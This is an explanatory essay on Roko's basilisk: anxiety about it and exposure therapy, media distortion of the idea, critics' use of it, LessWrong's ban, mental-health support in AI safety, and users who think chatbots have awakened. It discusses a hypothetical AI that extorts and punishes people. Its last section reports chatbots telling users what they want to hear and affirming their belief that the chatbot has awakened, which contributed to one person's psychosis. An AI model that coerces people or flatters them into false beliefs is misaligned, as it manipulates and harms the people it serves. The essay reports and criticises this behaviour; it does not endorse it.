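Suppose an engineer called Owen read about the basilisk two years ago and thinks it is nonsense. One evening he sees a headline about a new AI model and thinks, "What if it finds out that I did nothing?" Many people would dismiss the thought, but Owen takes it as a warning that he has overlooked something, and his stomach tightens.

A man who rejects the argument but is still afraid rereads a rebuttal explaining that an AI would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. He feels better for ten minutes, then wonders whether this holds for an AI that chooses by policy. He messages a friend who knows decision theory. She replies that a bluff would frighten people just as well, and he relaxes again.

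In bed, he starts to worry that he described the problem badly and that her answer does not count. He also realizes that he has thought about the AI in more detail than ever. He gets up to read the rebuttal again.

Owen already has good arguments, and his friend's answer is correct. His evening fits psychologist Jack Rachman's 2002 model of compulsive checking. According to the National Elf Service's summary, people check compulsively when they feel personally responsible for preventing harm and are unsure they have reduced the danger enough. Every rebuttal leaves Owen slightly unsure, and whenever he searches, he treats the question as his to settle. The brief relief also encourages him to search again.

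### Exposure and response prevention

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention (ERP). Patients deliberately face whatever sets off the fear, usually starting with something manageable, and do not carry out the compulsion. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many therapists thought interrupting a ritual could push a patient into psychosis.

Salkovskis describes the experiment that did most to establish the alternative. In 1976 Rachman and two colleagues put 12 compulsive checkers in a situation that gave them the urge to check. Checking reduced their anxiety immediately. When the researchers asked them not to check, their anxiety fell by a similar amount within an hour.

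In a related experiment in patients' homes, the researchers found that an experimenter's presence prevented much of the discomfort. They suspected that patients had passed some of their responsibility to the experimenter. That might explain why a friend's reassurance feels so good but wears off once the friend leaves. Therapists give patients exercises to do alone for the same reason.

A meta-analysis of 24 studies found that ERP reduced OCD symptoms by 0.75 standard deviations more than comparison conditions did, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient had milder symptoms than about 77% of comparison patients. Laws, Pellegrini and colleagues (2022), in *The Inflating Impact of Waiting-List Controls on Effect Size Estimates*, criticise this figure because some trials compared ERP with a waiting list, which makes a treatment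 look better than it is. Reid, Fineberg and colleagues (2021), in *Obsessive-compulsive disorder*, add that trials of psychological treatments for OCD are often too small and ignore the effects of medication.

*A scoping review investigating the use of exposure for the treatment* covers 11 trials that made a tougher comparison, between exposure and another active treatment, in people aged 14 to 24. Exposure still had an average advantage of 0.65 standard deviations, although some participants had post-traumatic stress or milder anxiety instead of OCD. ERP therefore seems to work, but it often leaves people with symptoms. Melchior, Franken and colleagues (2019), in *Metacognitive therapy versus exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, call its recovery rates relatively modest.

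When the fear is religious, the therapist has to separate the compulsion from the faith. Mathews and Sarawgi recommend asking families and religious leaders what counts as normal practice. If a patient repeats the Lord's Prayer until it feels right, they suggest trying conversational prayer, but they would not ask a Christian to pray to the universe. *What is scrupulosity OCD?*, published by NOCD, a company that sells this therapy, suggests sitting with the thought "Maybe I offended God?" without confessing. Mathews and Sarawgi also warn that joking about the fear can leave a patient feeling ashamed, which is a risk when many people find the fear ridiculous.

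By analogy, someone afraid of a future AI might read a short description of the basilisk and let the thought "Maybe an AI will judge me" stay, without looking up a rebuttal or making a donation. They would not have to insult chatbots or abandon a cause they believe in. Anything they would stop doing if no AI could ever find out is a good thing to practice not doing.

### Does a good rebuttal help?

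Salkovskis writes that therapists have long known that disputing whether an obsession is true doesn't help treat it. He compares reassurance to helping a compulsive washer wash. This seems to imply that nobody should explain to a frightened person why the basilisk argument fails.

Cognitive therapy can help as much as exposure. *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders* pooled five OCD trials with 290 patients and found no significant difference between the two at the end of treatment. Average scores on a 40-point scale of OCD severity fell by about 8 to 16 points in the exposure groups and about 6 to 16 in the cognitive therapy groups.

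Cognitive therapy for OCD, as Salkovskis practises it, focuses mostly on how a patient interprets the thought. He asks patients to compare two theories of their problem. For Owen, theory A would be that a future AI may punish him and he must find out how to prevent it. Theory B would be that his problem is worry about being punished, and that trying to be certain keeps him worrying. Owen has acted on theory A for two years. The therapist would ask how well that has worked and suggest trying theory B for three months.

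Unlike someone who already rejects the argument, a curious reader who has just come across it may not know the objections. One clear explanation could be all they need, and refusing to give it might suggest that there is something to hide. Some of the frightened readers who emailed RationalWiki may have needed only an explanation.

How a person reacts to the explanation is probably the best guide to the kind of help they need. Someone who wanted information will usually move on or ask something new out of interest, while someone who wanted reassurance will feel better briefly, then ask again or look for a smaller and stranger exception. This rule of thumb comes from work on OCD and may not fit everyone who fears the basilisk.

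A friend could answer the question properly once and then talk about the distress. Salkovskis tells patients who fear burglary that he cannot guarantee their house will be safe if they stop checking, but he can guarantee that their obsessional problem will continue if they keep checking. Owen's friend could similarly tell him that she cannot prove no AI will ever punish anyone, and that he will not prove it by reading for another hour.

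### When to see a clinician

Worry becomes a reason to see a clinician when it takes up a lot of time, causes serious distress or interferes with sleep, work or relationships. The American diagnostic manual gives more than an hour a day as an example of time-consuming obsessions or compulsions. McLean Hospital's *Understanding OCD and Religious Scrupulosity* warns that untreated scrupulosity can eventually damage family life, work and the ability to enjoy anything.

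People can ask for help without believing the basilisk argument or being sure they have OCD. The clinician does not need to understand decision theory, because treatment does not depend on settling whether the AI is possible. Describing how often the thought comes and what the person does to make it go away would be more useful than explaining the argument. Anyone about to leave a job or give away their savings mainly to quiet the fear should talk to a clinician first.

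Some symptoms call for urgent medical care instead of practice in tolerating doubt. They include thoughts of suicide, several days with almost no sleep, and a growing conviction that an AI is already sending messages or carrying out the punishment.

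## How has the idea affected public understanding of AI risk?

Roko described the punishing AI in his basilisk scenario as a reason not to build it, but popular accounts usually turn the idea into a demand that everyone help build it. Critics now cite the basilisk as a sign that fear of AI is a religion or a fantasy. It is unclear how much this has changed public opinion. Researchers have tested whether warnings of human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, and found little sign that they do.

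### How a warning became a demand

By 2015 RationalWiki's editors introduced the basilisk as "an argument used" to get people to accept certain beliefs about superintelligence "or even donate money to them". In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, Rob Bensinger complained that nobody who repeated this claim cited anyone who had used the argument that way. He suspected that other sites had picked up the claim from RationalWiki. He called this "citogenesis", a process in which repetition makes an unsupported claim look better sourced.

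Bensinger quoted two of the resulting articles. The website Outer Places said Roko had claimed that "we should all be working to appease an omnipotent AI". Business Insider summarized the moral as "You better help the robots make the world a better place", because otherwise they will kill you. Bensinger's best reconstruction was that the writers had copied from RationalWiki, but he did not show that either had relied on it.

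RationalWiki's account was spreading before the press took up the story. On 15 June 2014, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter quoted RationalWiki's description of distressed readers in a thread titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). Within minutes, commenters were comparing the idea to hell and LessWrong's users to Scientologists. One joked that they couldn't work out which organisation to donate to. Another found it odd that frightened users would hide their tracks instead of trying to stop people from building AI, apparently unaware that Roko had wanted something similar.

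David Auerbach's *Slate* article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", followed on 17 July. He described LessWrong users as "freaked out by Roko's Basilisk" and suggested that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger objected that the article did not address how many users believed it, if any did. Auerbach also wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko had mentioned only one person's nightmares, and that person later said they would not have called it a breakdown.

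Three claims therefore circulated without a documented example: that someone had used the argument to raise money, that LessWrong users in general believed it, and that it had caused several of them to have breakdowns. Bensinger thought the claim about money was especially unfair, because using a bad argument to extort money is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where somebody once posted one. He also put much of the blame on LessWrong's ban.

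By 2021, RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* no longer mentioned anyone using the argument, and it acknowledged that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated it. But its opening still presented the basilisk as a reason to accept these beliefs or fund them.

The demand also remains in *Redux*, an explainer on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, and in articles in The Conversation and Lawfare. Two recent critical essays, Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) and Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), repeat it.

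| Version | Whom the AI punishes |
|---|---|
| Roko, 2010 | Donors who knew about existential risk and gave less than all their disposable income |
| The Last Word on Nothing | Anyone who had heard such an AI was possible and did not drop everything to help create it |
| The Conversation | People who opposed or resisted its creation |
| Lawfare | People who knew a future AI was possible and did not do all they could to bring it about |
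| Canopy Forum | People who fail to work for its creation |
| Defector | People who foresaw the AI and either worked to prevent it or refused to take part |

In the later versions, the AI punishes bystanders and opponents instead of half-hearted supporters. This makes the story simpler and much closer to hell, and Epstein calls it "AI hell". Bensinger thought writers were tempted to turn a strange idea into the most similar religious one. They were also careless about easily checked facts, such as the date of Roko's post, which The Last Word on Nothing gives as 2011 and Canopy Forum as 2014.

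Correcting a misunderstanding about the basilisk does not always clear it up. A reader of The Last Word on Nothing told the writer that Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the basilisk because it upset people, not because he believed the argument. The writer apologised for any misrepresentation but called the two statements inconsistent, since Yudkowsky either took the basilisk seriously as an information hazard or did not. The statements are consistent if an unsound argument can still frighten people, or if someone might fix its flaws.

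### Songs, television and a celebrity romance

Many people have learned about the basilisk through entertainment. In 2015 Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as doomed to eternal torture by an AI, but also a little like Marie Antoinette. In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, discovered that she had made it first and contacted her. Many articles about the couple, including one in The Conversation, also explained the thought experiment.

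The television comedy *Silicon Valley* also mentioned Roko's basilisk. In *La extraña teoría/dilema/experimento mental del Basilisco de Roko*, Alvy (2018) wrote on a Spanish technology blog that he had started looking it up as soon as the episode ended. A play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran at a Washington festival that year, and a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror* refers to the idea. A joke or a plot needs only the name and the threat, so audiences could easily miss the decision theory and Roko's purpose. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) described the basilisk as "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong or technology enthusiasts in general.

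### How critics use it now

The mockery became more pointed after Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An October 2025 article in the New Statesman (2025) called him "not, however, a serious person". It mentioned that the basilisk came from his forum, that Peter Thiel had given his institute early funding, and that Musk and Grimes had bonded over a joke. These details describe Yudkowsky's associations but don't show whether his argument about AI is wrong.

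*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a July 2026 post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, quotes Carl Brown, who writes as Internet of Bugs. Brown calls the basilisk "even more unhinged than it sounds" and stresses that it came from the website of one of the book's authors. He admits that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still reveals how much power they think a superintelligence would have. The blogger goes further, calling the basilisk a vengeful God and the whole AI movement absurd.

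Brown's point about power is weaker than it looks. To torture people who died long ago, an AI would have to reconstruct their minds, and RationalWiki's editors argue that the information needed no longer exists. An AI could be extremely dangerous to living people without being able to do this. In a separate Internet of Bugs essay, *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Brown objects that "doomers" use their central terms ambiguously. This is a better criticism because it concerns what they claim about AI.

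Critics turned to the subculture around LessWrong again in September 2026. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. The next day, Albert Burneko began his response in Defector with the basilisk.

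Burneko called the warnings laughable when applied to today's AI, which he compared to autocorrect. He observed that most of the people who issue them keep building AI. In his view, they want the public to treat AI as inevitable, so that the only question left is how to manage it. He saw the same trick in the basilisk, where people decide what the future must be and then obey it, and he called the idea "a deeply evil enticement to abandon the concept of human intention altogether".

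Burneko's question about people who keep working on something they call deadly is fair, though it doesn't apply to Coxon, who had left. Coxon and Hubinger were warning about the coming years, so the limits of present chatbots don't refute their warnings. Burneko also misunderstood Roko's basilisk. Roko's conclusion was much closer to Burneko's own position than to the one he was attacking.

A week later, Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argued that the public cannot judge Coxon's warning without understanding the subculture behind it. He described a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people watched the lights go out one by one and heard the organiser say, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He also listed the community's stranger products, including a Harry Potter fan fiction that drew in recruits, workshops that former participants call coercive, and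 the Zizians, whom he described as a splinter sect linked to six deaths.

Duncan has a good reason to look at this community. Its members work in AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund them, and anyone asked to trust those institutions may want to know how their staff think and behave. But the members' habits are much weaker evidence about the technology. By Duncan's own account, Coxon had spent three years on the early training of large models, and that experience is more useful for judging his warning than a detail like the tugboat.

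Coverage of the Zizians had already made such associations easy. In 2025, *The Nation* and *Vox* both included the basilisk in their accounts of the group, although LaSota's fears differed from Roko's argument. A reader could associate the violence a few people were accused of with the community they had left, and then with anyone who worries about AI.

Critics also use the basilisk against the other side of the AI debate. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) uses it to attack technology investors, who, according to the blog, fund AI with cult-like devotion because they hope to become digital gods. A Canopy Forum piece opens with the basilisk to argue that a religion-like ideology could capture AI regulation. Because the basilisk can be applied equally well to investors, researchers and regulators, it does little to show which of them is wrong.

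### Does a rejected argument count against the warnings?

According to LessWrong, its users mostly rejected the argument. Even if they had all accepted it, that mistake would not refute their other arguments about AI risk or show that AI is safe. Many people outside LessWrong also worry about AI risk.

Roko's fear is also nearly the opposite of the usual one. He imagined an AI whose makers had succeeded in giving it humanity's values, while most people who warn about AI fear that its makers will fail to do so.

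RationalWiki's editors make a more careful version of the criticism. They accept that LessWrong's leading writers reject the basilisk but point out that those writers defend almost all of its premises, including their views on copied minds, quantum branches and tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Readers who find these premises absurd have some reason to trust the writers' judgment less. But people can argue that AI is dangerous without relying on any of the three, provided that the probability of disaster is not tiny.

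Experts who worry about extinction usually do not rely on tiny probabilities. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Such estimates are guesses and may be far too high, but they are much larger than the one-in-a-trillion odds of a Pascal's mugging. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to dismissals of AI risk, disputes a *Washington Post* article quoting critics who thought claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Its title refers to the principle that a large enough disaster deserves attention even when it is fairly unlikely. Insurers and engineers routinely apply this principle, and it leads to Pascal's mugging only when people consider the size of the disaster and ignore how unlikely it is.

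### Extreme stakes and extreme conduct

Critics have a stronger case when they say that apocalyptic beliefs can make extreme behaviour seem reasonable. Some people in the community agree. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality told *The New York Times* in 2025 that many people expect AI either to bring utopia or to kill everyone, which she thought was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Salamon had known LaSota for years and had watched others struggle with the same ideas, so her opinion carries more weight than an outsider's.

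The danger extends beyond the Zizians. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) describes a man accused of attacking OpenAI's Sam Altman. The accused man had mused in an online chat about violence against technology leaders, called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". Accelerationists, who want AI development to proceed without regulation, blamed the "doomers".

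Almost any crime can seem small to someone who believes that everyone will die unless a project stops. To justify the crime, they would still have to show that it would stop the project, and an attack on one executive would leave every other laboratory running. A frightened or angry person may not consider this. The danger exists whether or not the forecast of extinction is correct. It comes from the perceived stakes rather than from the basilisk, which Religion News Service does not connect with the suspect's motives.

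### Confusion, discredit and distraction

The basilisk could confuse the public about what the danger of AI is. Someone who hears that AI experts fear a machine that tortures its opponents may decide that there is nothing to worry about, or that helping to build the machine would be safer. Brown suspects that the story does damage even when people learn not to take the torture seriously, because an impression of an impossibly powerful AI "sticks in people's heads". He gives no data for this, but it could be tested.

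The idea may also discredit the worry about losing control of AI, even among people who understand it, because of the people and ideas associated with it. The essays by Burneko and Duncan show writers encouraging this reaction, but not how many readers share it. The attention to Coxon's warning suggests that the effect has limits, although nobody can say how people would have reacted if they had never heard of LessWrong. Duncan reports that more than 100 million people viewed the warning within a day, though that figure counts views rather than people, and that more than two dozen members of Congress called for action.

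Researchers could measure either effect by giving some participants an article that links AI warnings to the basilisk or the Zizians, giving others the same warnings alone, and asking everyone what the danger is and how credible they find it. It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment, and the closest ones measured something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot see how the danger affects their own lives. If they are right, extinction warnings would struggle to hold attention even if Roko had never posted the basilisk.

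There is better evidence on the worry that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

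Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed their answers.

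| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
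| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven ratings for immediate harm fell, and the larger third study did not reproduce that drop. The ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm. The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many tests will look significant by chance. Participants in the third study considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely, whatever they had read. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

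The experiments tested a few headlines about catastrophe in general, not the basilisk or years of coverage. They also measured individuals' opinions, while many critics worry more about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the results leave open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Even if every voter worries about both catastrophe and these documented harms, a regulator with a small staff might have to choose which to work on first.

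## What has the AI safety community learned from responding?

The best-supported lesson is that angrily deleting an alarming idea in public draws attention to it. The community agrees much less about what to do instead. Explaining why the basilisk argument fails seems to help curious readers more than frightened ones. It is hard to tell whether warnings about dangerous people work. No controlled study has tested any of these responses, so the lessons come from moderators' experience, personal testimony and hindsight.

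| Response | Mostly agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Banning the subject | The public ban spread the idea | Whether quiet removal works better |
| Explaining the argument | Rebuttals should be easy to find | How long to keep arguing with someone who is frightened |
| Mental-health support | People under strain should have it | Whether the strain comes from the stakes or from insecure jobs |
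| Warning and exclusion | Tolerance of unusual people needs limits | Whether the warnings about LaSota came too late or made her seem more powerful |
| Guidance on "awakened" chatbots | Be polite and give reasons | How confidently to deny that a chatbot is conscious |

### The ban in hindsight

Yudkowsky said he had followed an obvious general procedure of not posting possible information hazards on the internet. In 2014 he added that experts should never discuss such ideas, even to explain why one fails, because somebody might then repair it. LessWrong's 2015 wiki page quotes different advice from Bostrom's 2011 paper: "In many cases, the best response is no response". Bostrom meant that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

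Yudkowsky's procedure makes most sense for someone deciding whether to publish. Roko's post was already on a busy forum when Yudkowsky acted, so deleting it could help only if it meant that fewer people eventually read the idea. Bostrom's advice would probably have been to leave the post up for commenters to reject, as they were already doing. But Bostrom qualified his advice with "in many cases", and a recipe for a weapon might still be worth removing after it has been posted.

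LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk made the idea better known, an example of the Streisand effect. LessWrong's page on the basilisk compares it to shock sites and online horror stories, which people share partly because they enjoy alarming one another. The ban also left RationalWiki as the main source on the affair for several years.

Rob Bensinger called the ban "a bad strategy" in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, whether or not Yudkowsky thought the argument was dangerous. A loud public scolding was the wrong way to handle an argument that somebody might repair, and years of deletions were a poor way to teach people to take real hazards seriously if nobody could repair it.

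Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and would have kept quiet if he had known what would follow. But he still defended deleting Roko's post.

A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that people never hear about censorship that works. If moderators quietly remove a hundred posts and one removal becomes a scandal, outsiders see only that failure. The commenter said a bot on Reddit's technology forum had deleted every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Another user doubted that active members would overlook a sudden lack of replies.

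The objection is a good reason not to conclude from one famous failure that suppression usually fails, and LessWrong's page also has a warning against generalising from an isolated and unusual incident. But the objection doesn't justify the 2010 ban, which began with a public outburst in capital letters. Quiet removal also doesn't help people who have already read the idea and want to talk about it, like those who wrote to RationalWiki's editors.

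### Explaining the argument openly

The 2015 wiki page explained Roko's reasoning and the main objections to it, and Bensinger invited readers to ask questions. LessWrong users finally had an answer they could link to, but journalists continued to repeat the wrong version of the story, and frightened readers kept arriving.

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (May 2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote that about one new user a month posted about this fear. Other users used to reply with explanations, but in Raemon's experience "no amount of explanation is really satisfying" to people caught in a loop of anxiety. Clinicians report the same about reassurance for obsessive worry.

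Andrew Critch had tried a different kind of explanation two months earlier. Several people had told him that thinking about acausal trade (bargains between agents that cannot communicate) had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blamed how others had presented the subject, with too much focus on the worst possible bargains. In *Acausal normalcy*, he wrote that he knew of no powerful information hazard in acausal trade that survives careful reasoning, and that he meant this to be "comforting rather than dismissive".

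Critch argued that distant civilisations would have little reason to simulate one another to strike private deals. They could reach agreement with less effort by reasoning about which norms most of them would accept, much as moral philosophers do. He expected these norms to include respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. On this view, a blackmailer would belong to a large society that might disapprove of blackmail.

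Two agents reasoning about each other seem to face an endless regress, since each has to work out what the other expects it to do. Critch's answer uses Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement "this agent keeps the norm" and ☐*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". The lemma applies to an agent for which ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x* is provably true. In words, the agent keeps the norm if it can prove that it will keep the norm whenever there is a proof that it will.

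1. If *x* is true, then ☐*x* → *x* is true as well, as a matter of plain logic.
2. Any proof of *x* can therefore be turned into a proof of ☐*x* → *x*.
3. By the agent's rule, a proof of ☐*x* → *x* makes *x* true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that a proof of *x* makes *x* true, which is the statement ☐*x* → *x*.
5. Since steps 1 to 4 prove that statement, the condition in the agent's rule is met.
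6. The agent keeps the norm.

The proof shows that such reasoning can end, but not that real civilisations would reason this way or which norms they would choose. A reviewer who liked the essay overall doubted that proofs were the right model, because searching for them is impractical. The reviewer also thought Critch gave little mathematical support for boundaries as a central norm. The reviewer further suggested that humans may already have shown, by how they treat animals, that others need not cooperate with them, which is a fair philosophical objection but would hardly comfort a frightened reader.

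Raemon recommended Critch's essay to worried users as a healthier way to think about the subject. One of them, who had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months, replied that it made the idea "a bit more scary". The reaction is understandable, because Raemon had just reassured readers that no human brain could simulate an AI in enough detail to be blackmailed, and then quoted Critch's argument that simulation is unnecessary. The points are compatible, because reasoning about widely shared norms is much easier than knowing whether one particular AI would carry out a threat, but an anxious reader could easily miss that difference.

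In a January 2026 LessWrong thread, *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal extortion is ineffective?*, another user asked for one clear reason not to worry. People gave many patient answers, but the user found a new doubt in nearly every one. One person said they had resolved to side against anyone who makes such threats and expected cooperative groups to be the strongest. The user felt "slightly better" and asked why those groups would be stronger, then worried that the reason given might not apply to AIs that humans create.

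That April the same user published *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a long post that reviewed the answers and found most of them inconclusive. It took many people's continued distress despite the rebuttals as a sign that the threat could work. Other users voted the post down to −8 points. One user replied that preoccupation with the basilisk was a bad use of time for anyone but a professional decision theorist.

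This is one person's case, so it shows that even expert answers can fail to end someone's worry, but not how often they succeed. Readers who are satisfied by an explanation also have little reason to come back and say so. Raemon's post received few votes, and he wondered whether readers disliked his assumption that worried people have an anxiety problem rather than a question. The same person can have both an anxiety problem and a question.

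### Support for worried people

Raemon advised sleeping, exercising, seeing friends and considering a therapist. He suggested asking a friend to take the fear seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of moving on afterwards. The limit makes it easier for a friend to agree and might keep the talks from becoming endless reassurance. He guessed that depression or anxiety needing medical attention played a part in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month. But he admitted that he had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and that he did not know what works.

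Most of the community's support is for people who fear that AI will kill everyone, not for those who fear that it will punish them. In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022, expanded 2023) collected essays on living with the first fear. They warned that the collection could not replace professional help and that advice that suits one person may harm another. They also thought that the essays urging readers to take heroic responsibility for the world might crush people who already felt overburdened. Someone with scrupulosity would probably do better to skip those essays.

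Surveys suggest that strain is common in the field. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 59% of the AI safety workers surveyed had experienced burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety or worry. The typical respondent named six problems, though few appeared to have a clinical disorder. One commenter compared the results with surveys of early-career academics that an AI model had helped find.

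| Problem | AI safety | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42%, if frequent |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24%, if severe |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% to 27%, with symptoms of depression |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51%, over work-related mental health |

The surveys asked different questions, so small differences between the columns are not very informative. The commenter suspected that much of the distress comes from long hours, competition and insecure careers, and that people may prefer the more flattering explanation, that their work is uniquely important. Another user replied that AI safety is well funded, so similar rates of distress suggest that the burden of thinking about catastrophe is a cause. The first commenter answered that much of the work consists of short fellowships, and that one leading programme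 now accepts 4% to 7% of applicants.

A psychotherapist who treats people in the field supports the view that it is unusual, describing patterns "highly specific to this group" in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*. But a therapist sees only people who seek help, and the survey cannot separate the two causes.

People may not use the support they are offered. One directory lists 80 coaches and therapists, but a coach with nearly five years in practice reported only about a dozen inquiries from the effective altruism community outside its conferences. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free peer-led therapy groups, also has trouble reaching people. The organisation itself estimates that its programme might add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week.

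### Living with high stakes

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, recommends "strategic hypocrisy", which means saving for retirement and having children if you want them, even if you expect the world to end soon. In *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, Brennan told Beam (2025) that people who live as though the world will end in five years are "just going to go insane", even if the forecast is right.

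For most people this is not really hypocrisy. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% still sees an 80% chance of needing a pension. An essay on Scammell and DivineMango's list makes a similar point by comparing a 2% risk of an AI apocalypse with the roughly 14% lifetime risk of dying of cancer, which few people treat as a reason to give up on long-term plans. The comparison is less useful to people who think disaster is nearly certain, and Brennan's advice is aimed more at them.

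Anna Salamon directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a hub of the rationalist community, so her comparison of all-or-nothing thinking about AI to a doomsday cult was partly self-criticism. In an earlier essay, she accepted that AI is in an important sense an emergency but argued that most people should not exhaust themselves over it, because neglecting sleep and friends makes sense for a crisis lasting days but not for work that may take decades.

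The stakes may really be that high, though. Under his own post on extortion, Raemon wrote that AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century. He thought people should take in that possibility, grieve if they need to, and then do whatever seems right. He also conceded that the arguments for AI doom and for acausal extortion probably look equally bewildering to a newcomer, and that it is hard for people to tell when they have thought about either for long enough.

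Salamon and Raemon can both be right, because a group can make an accurate forecast and still use it to excuse overwork, secrecy or obedience. Salamon's advice against burning out holds even if the danger is real. The harder problem is how to talk about a serious risk without making listeners feel personally responsible for humanity's survival, and nobody in the community claims to have solved it.

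### Warnings about LaSota

The community was slow to agree on what to do about Ziz LaSota. Beam reports that LessWrong barred her and that some event organisers hired security to keep her and her followers out. Mojave's website warned possible recruits well before the first death. After the attacks in Vallejo and Pennsylvania, someone posted a "community warning" that told people to call 911 if they saw her. In January 2025, after two more people had died in Vermont, a LessWrong administrator was still asking how to prevent further killings.

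Some users answered that the community should have removed LaSota sooner. Yudkowsky told Beam that many early rationalists thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some of the people they welcomed turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". This is easier to see in hindsight, since people who met LaSota in those years have recalled her as odd, but not much odder than others at the same events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that there was about a 55% chance she would have led some other cult if she had never found rationalism. If he is right, removing her earlier might have moved the danger elsewhere.

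Warnings can also make a person seem more powerful. Mojave called LaSota "a master manipulator" who was extremely good at selling nonsense. Salamon had the impression that LaSota wanted to feel special and to be a main character in the story of AI, and a website about the danger she posed gave her a version of that role. Some LessWrong users even treated her writing as an information hazard. One former reader recalled being hooked for years, partly by a compulsive fear that LaSota was going to win.

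Others on the forum argued for a plainer warning. A reader who has heard that a blog is cartoonishly evil may find some sensible passages there, decide that the critics exaggerated and start to trust the rest. It would be more accurate to say that parts of the blog are reasonable, that several people's lives went badly wrong after they got involved, and that long private contact with the group is riskier than reading about it. This warning also gives the reader less to be curious about.

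Mojave's website did not stop everyone, since Ophelia Bauckholt and her companion withdrew from their friends years after it appeared. But nobody can count the people who read the warning and stayed away, just as nobody can count the times censorship worked. Excluding followers along with their leader protects other people at events, but it can also leave a follower who is having doubts with fewer friends outside the group to turn to.

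### Users who think a chatbot has awakened

By July 2025 LessWrong's moderators had a much larger problem, as Raemon reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day believed they had discovered a self-aware process while talking to a chatbot, the kind of belief Spiralism grew around. He suspected the chatbots were recommending LessWrong as a place to post about it. He asked for a standard article to talk these users out of what he called their "delusional state".

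*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (JustisMills, 2025) is a response that avoids most of the mistakes of 2010. JustisMills promises not to demean the reader or their AI companion, and says the truth is more interesting than "it's fake", but that "it also isn't real". Developers train a chatbot first to predict text and then to give answers that people like. The model picks up small clues about what a user wants, so leading questions about awakening get matching answers. One person JustisMills quotes had asked such questions as a game and ended up with a psychosis that lasted about a week and a half.

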